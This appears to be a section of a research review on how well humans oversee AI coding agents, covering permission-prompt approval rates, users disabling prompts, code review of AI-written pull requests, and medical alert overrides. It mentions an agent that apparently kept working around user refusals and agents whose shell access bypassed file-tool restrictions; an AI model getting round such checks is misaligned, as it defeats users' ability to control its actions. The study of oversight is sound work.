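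The reviewers may also check less carefully because they rely on each other. If each person's catch rate fell from 13.6% to 7%, two independent reviewers would stop about as many dangerous commands as one did before. Some of Braz's reviewers similarly assumed that a separate assessment would cover security, but there was none.

Many hospitals have long required a second nurse to check certain medicines. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than a single check. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses in a children's hospital and found that very few of the required double checks were independent. The first nurse usually shared information that could influence the second. A developer who asks a colleague to approve "a quick fix for the tests" also gives the colleague information that could influence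 the review.

Two reviewers can more easily work independently if each records a decision before seeing the other's, as in some double reading of cancer screening images. Even then, adding a second reviewer who has not been told what to look for may help less than giving the first reviewer better instructions. In Braz's experiment, reviewers without guidance found 12% of the flaws. Adding a second unguided reviewer would have raised this to 23% at most if their errors were independent, while telling one reviewer to look for security problems raised it to 54%.

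## Usage logs and surveys of coding-agent users

Usage logs are the most direct evidence about incidental approvers because they record people trying to finish their own work, whereas participants in the experiments knew they were being studied. The logs show how often people refuse a request, interrupt an agent or turn the prompts off. They can't be used to calculate the share of bad actions that people catch, because nobody knows how many of the logged actions were bad.

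### Approvals, refusals and plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%, but it does not explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer actions that deserved a refusal. The user base was also growing quickly, so the two figures partly cover different people. The "don't ask again" option should have lowered the approval rate, because it removes prompts for commands that users would probably have kept approving.

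Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown in Plan Mode, compared with 3% of individual requests. According to Anthropic, the agent in Plan Mode sets out everything it intends to do, and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan before work starts. Anthropic takes the higher rejection rate as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, since a plan is written in ordinary sentences and arrives when the user is thinking about the task.

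The two rates don't prove it, though, because a plan covers many actions. Suppose users object to 3% of actions and reject any plan that contains at least one such action. If the objections are independent, users reject a plan of *n* actions with probability

1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which reaches 39% at about 16 actions. Anthropic introduced Plan Mode for tasks that need dozens. Real users don't read plans this mechanically, but the calculation shows that the same scrutiny per action could produce both rates.

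Users can also reject a plan over matters of taste, such as a preference for a different library. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, and it wastes little work because the agent hasn't built anything yet. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The developers cited the agent misunderstanding the task (65%) or choosing a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) much more often than the agent being about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

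A plan makes a bad approach easy to see, but it may not show the harmful commands the agent will run. "Bring the database in line with the project's files" sounds sensible, and a developer could approve it without learning that the agent will delete all the data to do so. Researchers could test whether people read plans more closely than approval prompts by planting the same harmful step in some of each and comparing how often people catch it.

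### Users who turn the prompts off

Many users have arranged not to see some or all of the prompts. Anthropic's August account gives several measures, which count different things:

| What Anthropic counted | Share | Counted among |
|---|---|---|
| Has written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Has a rule allowing any shell command | 5% | Same |
| Has a rule allowing an interpreter, such as Python | 43% | Same |
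| Has bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
| Started with prompts off | 25% | Interactive sessions |

An interpreter runs code written in a particular language. If a rule allows every Python command, the agent can write a Python program that deletes files and run it without asking. Anthropic therefore treats these rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything. The two kinds of broad rule account for 48 of the 49.5 percentage points, so almost everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the protection that prompts offer. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

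The 62% is easier to overinterpret because it includes users who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command and still answer prompts about everything else. The 25% is a share of sessions, so frequent users count for more than occasional ones.

UpGuard's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) provides a rough outside check on Anthropic's figure. The security company examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub and concluded that one in five developers let agents take high-risk actions without human oversight. That is well below Anthropic's figure, but UpGuard published it months earlier and may have defined unrestricted access more narrowly. People who publish their settings may also differ from other users, and a security company has a commercial interest in this kind of risk.

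The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still see, so it leaves out users who approve everything by turning prompts off.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a production database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

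Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manually approved sessions also had a higher rate of such harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Because Anthropic counted only flagged sessions, the gap depends partly on how many other sessions its safety systems flagged. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, 63 sessions in each contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all of these. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions overall, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common. The systems might flag auto mode sessions more often because those sessions run longer and contain more actions. If they flag them less often, the true gap is larger than the reported one. Anthropic doesn't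 say how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

Auto mode was still optional, so users also chose which mode to use. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves used manual approval where serious harm was most likely, which would make it look worse than it is. But people may also have given auto mode longer and more ambitious tasks, which had more chances to go wrong.

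Standing rules are another complication. In a manual session, a broad rule could let a harmful command run without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the command to the classifier. Some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody saw. This matters a great deal for judging how well people catch bad actions at a prompt, but little to a company choosing a default, because users write these rules in practice.

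The grading also adds some uncertainty. Anthropic doesn't report how well the model's grades matched human judgements, or whether it hid the permission mode from the model. If the model treated approval at a prompt as an explicit request, it would have undercounted harm in the manual sessions.

The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment on paid testers, and the two have different weaknesses. Unlike the testers, users in the flagged sessions were working on real projects, but the projects and tasks differed between modes. Together, the results make it likely that auto mode lets through less serious harm than ordinary manual use. How much less is very uncertain, and both comparisons come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

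### Neglect or monitoring

People who turn off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40%. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

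Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. Its other explanations are that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The people who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The study covered users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 must have averaged about five sessions a day.

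Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, since users who see no prompts can't refuse any. If a manually approved turn contains three prompts and the user refuses each with an independent probability of 7%, about 20% of such turns include at least one refusal. If another fifth of all turns then moved to automatic approval, refusals would disappear from about 4% of all turns, which is as large as the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9%. Anthropic doesn't report the number of prompts per turn, but experienced users could plausibly interrupt more without objecting more often overall.

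People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In another 7%, they had already received enough help. Anthropic doesn't list preventing a dangerous action among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented one.

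Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. A change in the number of interventions, in either direction, is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people watch the agent.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains independent logs of almost 18,000 sessions in public code repositories, which developers chose to record and share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. These early adopters were presumably experienced, but their rate is closer to that of beginners in Anthropic's data. Once the agent had finished, they "pushed back" much more often, correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46% of prompts.

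This is strong evidence that users don't accept whatever an agent produces. But they give most of this feedback after the agent has acted, when they can still replace a bad function but may not be able to recover a deleted database. Pushback is also a weak indicator of security. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote almost all the code as when people wrote more of it, though Baumann and colleagues found over three times as many security flaws per line in the agent-written commits.

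Users may also fail to interrupt an agent in time. A user who watches for ten minutes can stop an agent heading in the wrong direction, but a command that deletes a database may finish before they have read it. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic concedes that monitoring "too is fallible", because users must be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off track. It expects monitoring to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

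The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers who give agents more autonomy don't compensate with other safeguards. These developers also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use any of the safeguards in the survey. However, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but the survey couldn't measure how well they watched.

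Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on Claude Code data from an analytics company's customers, reports that human involvement was low in 9% of short turns and 83% of the longest ones. The higher figure does not necessarily indicate neglect, because Jellyfish defined a turn as the time between human inputs, so a long turn almost has to involve little typing. The measure would also count someone who silently read every line as uninvolved.

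Overall, the logs are more consistent with users shifting towards steering than with users simply losing interest. But steering mainly improves the finished work and protects much less against a single irreversible command.

### What users say they do

Researchers can use surveys to learn whether people read a request before answering it, which logs don't record. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so these groups overlap.

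The answers also depended on the question. When asked a more general question, 70.1% of the same respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. People can believe they are attentive and still skim most requests, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how many prompts they read.

The interviews help explain why people stop reading. One participant was concerned about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver something, said they wouldn't read anything and would test the result later. These accounts fit both habituation and the inspection formula, since the time each check takes is harder to spare under a deadline.

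Refusing a request may not prevent the action either. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found a permissible alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell. In a log, those refusals would look like successful checks even if the agent later did the same thing another way.

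Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one kind. That is much higher than the 20.6% who approve by default in the other survey, but it includes developers who often skip close review for only one kind of action. The figures for each kind are similar to the shares of Salerno's respondents who skim or approve by default.

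People who check code carefully are not reliably careful at approval prompts. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same person may therefore review code well, when they expect to look for mistakes, but do poorly at a prompt that interrupts them.

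Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Informed developers may rate their own behaviour more harshly, and the comparison group had only 46 people, so this doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives employers little reason to expect that circulating stories about accidents will be enough to make developers review actions carefully.

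Neither survey is representative. Salerno's team recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and more than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Wu's team discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Discarding them made the data more reliable, but the remaining respondents may be more patient at a permission prompt than the average developer.

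### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues. In 158 cases somebody suffered actual harm, and the rest described attacks researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

User review played a part in 105 of the public reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. The two groups overlap. If together they cover all 105 reports, 25 involved only an uninformative prompt, about a third as many as involved automatic approval.

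The uninformative prompts are a different problem from inattention. One was a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Neither category covers a user who carelessly approved a clear request. Such cases may be rare, but people may also prefer to report a confusing prompt rather than their own carelessness.

These reports can't show how often human approval works, because people rarely file a bug report after a refusal that prevents damage. When the reports made the timing clear, users had noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases. The share is probably lower in everyday use, because people who never notice a problem can't report it. Users who noticed quickly could not always undo the damage. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, the user could not fully recover what they had lost.

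### Where the logs and surveys agree and clash

Usage logs and surveys both suggest that people check individual actions less as they gain experience. The surveys also suggest that people try to save their attention for risky requests. In Salerno's survey, 76.6% said they were more careful about requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they are, they should refuse those requests more often, but Anthropic's published figures combine all kinds of prompt. Separate refusal rates for deletions and routine commands would help test this, though users might also refuse deletions more often because more of the proposed deletions are bad.

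The survey and log figures on interruptions are compatible because they measure different things. In Salerno's survey, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, which shows how many ever do so. The logs measure how often it happens, and they show interruptions in fewer than one turn in ten. Someone who interrupts 5% of turns would do so at least once on about half of their 14-turn working days.

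A more serious conflict is between the limits people say they set and the permissions they grant. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 23.4% said they would never let one delete files. Yet almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had a rule broad enough to let the agent do both without asking. If the survey respondents were like Claude Code's command-line users, at least one in ten would have settings that allow the access to sensitive data they said they would never give.

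These users aren't necessarily dishonest. Someone who allows all Python commands to avoid prompts about running tests may not realise that the rule also covers a script that reads their passwords. Zhong and colleagues found a related gap in 77 reports, where restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to its shell commands, so an agent blocked from reading a file could still print it from the shell.

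The claim to read carefully is also hard to reconcile with the tester experiment. If about half of the testers had read and understood every prompt, the testers as a group should have refused about half of the clearly dangerous commands, but they refused 13.6%. This may be partly because the testers had little at stake, but people may also overestimate how much they read. Salerno and colleagues suspect this too, and say the share of people who admit to growing less careful is probably an underestimate.

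None of these studies compared users' survey answers with the same users' logs. Researchers could ask developers which actions their agent can take without permission and then, with their consent, check the answers against their settings files. UpGuard found thousands of these files in public, so it would be fairly easy to recruit participants.

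## Code review records for AI-written changes

A whole team, and often the public, can see a pull request, while usually only the user sees a permission prompt. GitHub keeps each pull request's comments, approvals and merge, so researchers can study how people treat AI-written code across tens of thousands of changes. Some people in these records were meant to review the changes and others approved them incidentally, but the records seldom show which.

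### How a change gets merged

A developer or an agent edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, then opens a pull request to add those edits to the main version. The pull request shows every line that would change. Automated tests usually run on it, and people or AI review tools can comment. Reviewers can formally approve the change or ask for revisions. Someone with write permission then merges it, or sets GitHub to merge it once it meets the project's conditions.

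Those conditions largely determine the type of final approver. They may require a designed reviewer, or only any colleague with write permission. If the project sets no conditions, the developer who gave the agent its task can merge the result alone, as an incidental approver.

Reviewers rarely have criteria for AI-written changes. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) sampled contributor guides and similar documents that contained words such as "agent". Only 19 of the 145 repositories in the sample had any guidance on using AI agents, and it mostly asked contributors to disclose their use of AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub, of which 118 had a policy on AI contributions. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement.

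### Why the counts disagree

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61.38% had no recorded review, and only 15.9% had a recorded human reviewer.

These figures seem to suggest that people exempt AI-written code from review. But in the repositories where Duma and colleagues had both kinds of change, human-written ones were about as likely to have a human reviewer:

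| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI review only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Human and AI review | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Human review only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human review | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the remaining repositories, 74% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review and 10% had a human reviewer, figures calculated here by subtraction. Review therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an AI wrote the change, although Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

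Within the same repositories, the kind of human involvement differs between agent-written and human-written pull requests. Among those with any review, humans were the only reviewers for 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, pull requests with a human reviewer averaged 1.4 human comments if an agent wrote them and 2.4 if a person did.

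This is some evidence that people evaluate agents' work less, but it is weaker than it looks from the numbers. A reviewer may have to read carefully to find the problem they tell the agent to fix. The remaining comments also include some like "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), which don't show that anyone evaluated the code.

Gao and colleagues found a much wider gap. Among merged pull requests that developers had produced with an agent, 79.0% had no comment or review from anyone except their creator and AI bots, compared with 19.8% of human-written ones. The share was only 1.7% when the agent's own account had opened the pull request.

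Much of the difference between 79.0% and 1.7% probably comes from whose account opened the pull request. If Devin, an agent made by Cognition, opens it from its own account, the developer who requested the work counts as an outside reviewer. If the developer runs an agent on their own computer and opens the pull request themselves, their reading doesn't count as a review, even if they check the code just as well.

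Developers who had no earlier code in a project got the least feedback on their AI-assisted changes. In Gao's results table, 87% of these developers' merged changes had no outside comment or review, and merging took just over four hours on average, compared with 3.7 days for similar developers working without AI. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easier tasks. They also did not match developers' alternative usernames, so some apparent newcomers may have contributed to the project before.

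In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

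Counting the developer as a reviewer is useful for measuring how often any person looked at the code, and leaving the developer out is useful for measuring how often someone else did.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the level for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. They contrast this with research by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, since a project may start to require a reviewer for every agent-written change while each reviewer, having seen hundreds of them, reads less closely.

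Averages also depend on how researchers weight the projects. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories from organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no detectable AI use, and that rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. The gap disappeared when they weighted each repository by its number of core contributors. In June 2026, the weighted rates were 78.2% without detectable AI use and 78.1% with it.

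Suppose one project has 50 contributors and reviews 80% of its 1,000 AI-written changes, while another has two contributors and reviews 40% of its 1,000. Counting every change equally gives a review rate of 60%. Weighting by contributors gives 78%, because the small project hardly counts. The 78% figure better describes the project a typical contributor works in, but the 60% figure is more relevant to safety, since an unreviewed change can do harm however few people work on the project.

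Human review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume and did not determine how much of the accounts' code AI had written.

Reviewers in these projects also wrote fewer comments per line. In early 2024, they left about 4.0 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes without detectable AI use and 1.4 on those with it. Larger changes account for more than half of the decline from 4.0 to 1.8. The average reviewed pull request without detectable AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on each fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. AI-assisted pull requests also received about 1.1 comments each, but averaged about 770 lines.

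The actual difference may be larger than the measured one, because many AI tools leave no trace in the record, so code that developers wrote with them is in the group without detectable AI use.

### A company where the reviewers' load doubled

Company records show more clearly what happens when AI-written changes arrive faster than people can review them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

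By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of its new pull requests as AI-written. The volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
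| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The share of pull requests approved silently stayed flat, but each reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals because the volume had grown. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. One would expect this if reviewers had a roughly fixed amount of time for detailed reviews and silently approved much of the rest.

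The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew faster than the total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the period, while the number without human review rose from about 11 to roughly 99.

GitHub records a silent approval the same way whether the reviewer read the code carefully for ten minutes or didn't read it at all. A reviewer may also have nothing to add because the code is good, or because an AI tool has already pointed out its problems. The growth in silent approvals is therefore consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it.

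Duma and colleagues treated every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell silent approval from neglect. If He and colleagues had done the same, they would have reported a fall in the company's human review rate from 39% to 21%, instead of from 89% to 68%. Comparing the company's review rate directly with those in the repositories Duma and colleagues studied is therefore misleading.

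People can also read code without approving it on GitHub. A developer might go through an agent's changes line by line in their editor before opening a pull request, then merge it straight away. The public record would look the same as if they had read nothing.

### What flat defect measures can mean

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests even as human review became less common. If people had stopped catching serious mistakes, the company might have had to revert more of its changes.

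He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been generally busier. After adjustment, the two effects differed by 0.3 points, a difference easily explained by chance.

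Less reassuringly, at the AI usage levels of April 2026, each developer made an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. AI tools also write more regular titles, which may make their bug fixes easier to identify.

The missing human reviews might have prevented few defects. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 15% of the changes that resulted from code review concerned how the program worked. The rest concerned matters such as structure and documentation. Review may also give little protection against some defects, since Braz's reviewers found only 12% of the planted security flaws when nobody had told them to look for any.

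Even then, the reviews may have been worthwhile because they also spread knowledge of the code. A team that loses this knowledge may not notice until something breaks and nobody understands the module. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing developers' understanding partly for this reason.

Alternatively, other checks may have compensated. AI review became much more common at the company, and the models that wrote the code improved. Developers may also have tested their work more before submitting it. Because these changes may have overlapped, the company's totals can't separate their effects.

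Public records provide little evidence of how well AI review replaces human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of those with only AI reviewers (127 of 281) and 68.4% of those with only human reviewers. This difference doesn't show that the AI reviewers were worse at finding defects, because they may have identified real problems that nobody fixed, or maintainers may have ignored changes they didn't want. Some of the people who merged the 127 pull requests may also have read the code without commenting.

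The defect measures may also be too coarse. Suppose a review with written comments stops a serious defect in one of every 200 pull requests. The share receiving such a review fell by 18 percentage points, so 1,800 of every 10,000 pull requests lost it, and nine more serious defects would get through. Even if all nine led to reverts, the revert rate would rise by only 0.09 percentage points. That increase would be very hard to see in the company's monthly figures, but the defects could matter a great deal to its customers.

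Many defects also don't lead to a revert. Developers may fix them in a later change or not discover them for months. A leaked password needs replacing even if someone reverts the code that leaked it. The evidence supports the conclusion of He et al. that there was no sudden drop in quality, but it is too weak to show that the missing reviews were redundant.

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with the same number of human-written ones. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. But developers mostly gave agents repetitive, well-structured work such as documentation and tests. The sample also left out changes that reviewers had rejected, so the study couldn't measure how many bugs reviewers kept out.

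### Signs of closer scrutiny

Some records suggest that people examine AI-written changes more closely than human-written ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human-written ones, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them: Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Pull requests from the fifth agent, OpenAI's Codex, drew significantly fewer. Across all five agents, the average was 2.24 comments, compared with 1.54 for human-written pull requests.

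The median was one comment in both groups, so a small number of long discussions account for the higher average. In Duma's data, agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-written changes in the repositories with both kinds, so a total that includes agents' comments is a poor measure of human attention.

Codex may differ because of where its users talk to it. The count of GitHub comments includes instructions that developers give an agent on the pull request, but not corrections they make in the agent's own app before opening the pull request. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that Codex's changes are easier to review or that developers give it simpler tasks.

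Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that human reviews of AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds of conversation than human reviews of human-written code. The latter averaged 1.76 rounds, so the increase was only about 0.2 rounds. In two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code, the agent joined in and the discussion continued past the first human review. An agent that answers every remark will lengthen the discussion even if the reviewer looks no more closely at the code.

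The company study's evidence is stronger because He and colleagues counted only human comments and compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, AI-written changes received about 9% more comments than other changes. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the final decision, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have needed more explanation, or the changes may have waited longer for busy people. The study relied on the company's own label to identify AI-written changes, which may have been more complex in ways the adjustment missed.

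This result is compatible with the growth in silent approvals, because AI-written changes can attract slightly more discussion than similar human-written ones even while the total volume of changes leaves reviewers less time for each.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who said the effort they put into reviewing an AI-written change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a clear reason and evidence that it worked beyond passing the automated tests. They also wanted a contributor who answered questions and a person who would remain responsible after the merge. If reviewers do as they say, a well-explained change may get a thorough review while a poorly explained one waits or gets rejected.

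### What reviewers look at

Eye tracking can detect some of the reading that reviewers do without leaving a comment. Khojah and colleagues asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files while a device recorded where they looked. People had written all the original code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were released. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of "CodeForgeAI", a fictional tool, and varied which participants saw each label, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

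Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages, but their eyes jumped about the same distance between pauses. Longer jumps suggest that a reader is skipping material, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly.

The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of them participants found. They cite another experiment in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped. It may also mean that participants found the labelled code harder to understand.

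Other experiments found that reviewers look at different things when they believe a machine wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues describe work by Bertram and colleagues, in which people shifted their gaze from the code to its tests. This shift is sensible if someone else wrote the tests, but tests written by the same agent may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) cites a study by Huang and colleagues, which used eye tracking and medical imaging and also found that people reviewed code differently depending on who they thought had written it.

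The participants in Khojah's experiment were more like dedicated reviewers than incidental approvers. Reviewing was their only task, and they had up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines. Busy reviewers may not be able to spend 60% longer on AI-written code. The label may also lose its effect as it becomes common. At the company He and colleagues studied, about nine in ten pull requests eventually carried one.

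Fourteen of the 32 participants also used the prompt that came with the labelled code, to check whether the code did what the developer had asked or to understand its purpose. A colleague who didn't request an agent's change can do this only if the pull request includes the prompt.

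## Professional sign-off in medicine, insurance and child welfare

Anyone with write permission can approve an agent's code, but employers and the law reserve some decisions for trained professionals. Doctors prescribe drugs and read screening images, insurers' doctors sign refusals to pay, and child-welfare workers decide which reports to investigate. These people are appointed and qualified, so their track records help show whether appointment and expertise are enough to make approval reliable. Much of the evidence concerns fixed rules and statistical risk scores, which are older and simpler than today's AI models.

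### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. This reverses the roles in a permission prompt, because the person proposes the action and the software warns against it. But like a permission prompt, the alert interrupts other work and can usually be dismissed with a click or two.

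*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. An override rate, like an approval rate, is a poor measure of how well people judge. In one of these studies, prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Clinicians who later examined the cases judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Prescribers had therefore wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

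The share of appropriate overrides can also mislead. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in American primary care from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of them, and 68% of a sample of overrides were appropriate. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care doctors override about 90% of such alerts and that 84% of those overrides are appropriate. These figures set an upper limit on the catch rate, which here is the share of alerts worth accepting that doctors accepted.

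| Out of 100 interaction alerts | Accepted | Rightly overridden | Wrongly overridden | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 40 | 41 | 19 | 68% |
| Intensive care | 10 | 76 | 14 | 41% |

The rates in the last column are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that every accepted alert was warranted. The primary-care sample also came from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, and their overrides may not be typical. Even so, intensive-care doctors could be right about most of the alerts they dismissed and still miss more than half of the alerts that mattered.

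The safety of some overrides depends on what the doctor does next. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of drug interaction alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). Their most common stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, but selecting that reason doesn't ensure that anyone does the monitoring. Only five of the studies in Poly's review looked at whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five found more adverse drug effects.

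These prescribers had expertise, access to the patient's record and authority to override, but they had little time, and most alerts they saw were not worth acting on. In *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, doctors spent a median of seven seconds on warnings that a patient's genes might affect a drug. That leaves little time to look anything up, though a doctor who already knows the patient may not need longer, and the study recorded only 26 alerts.

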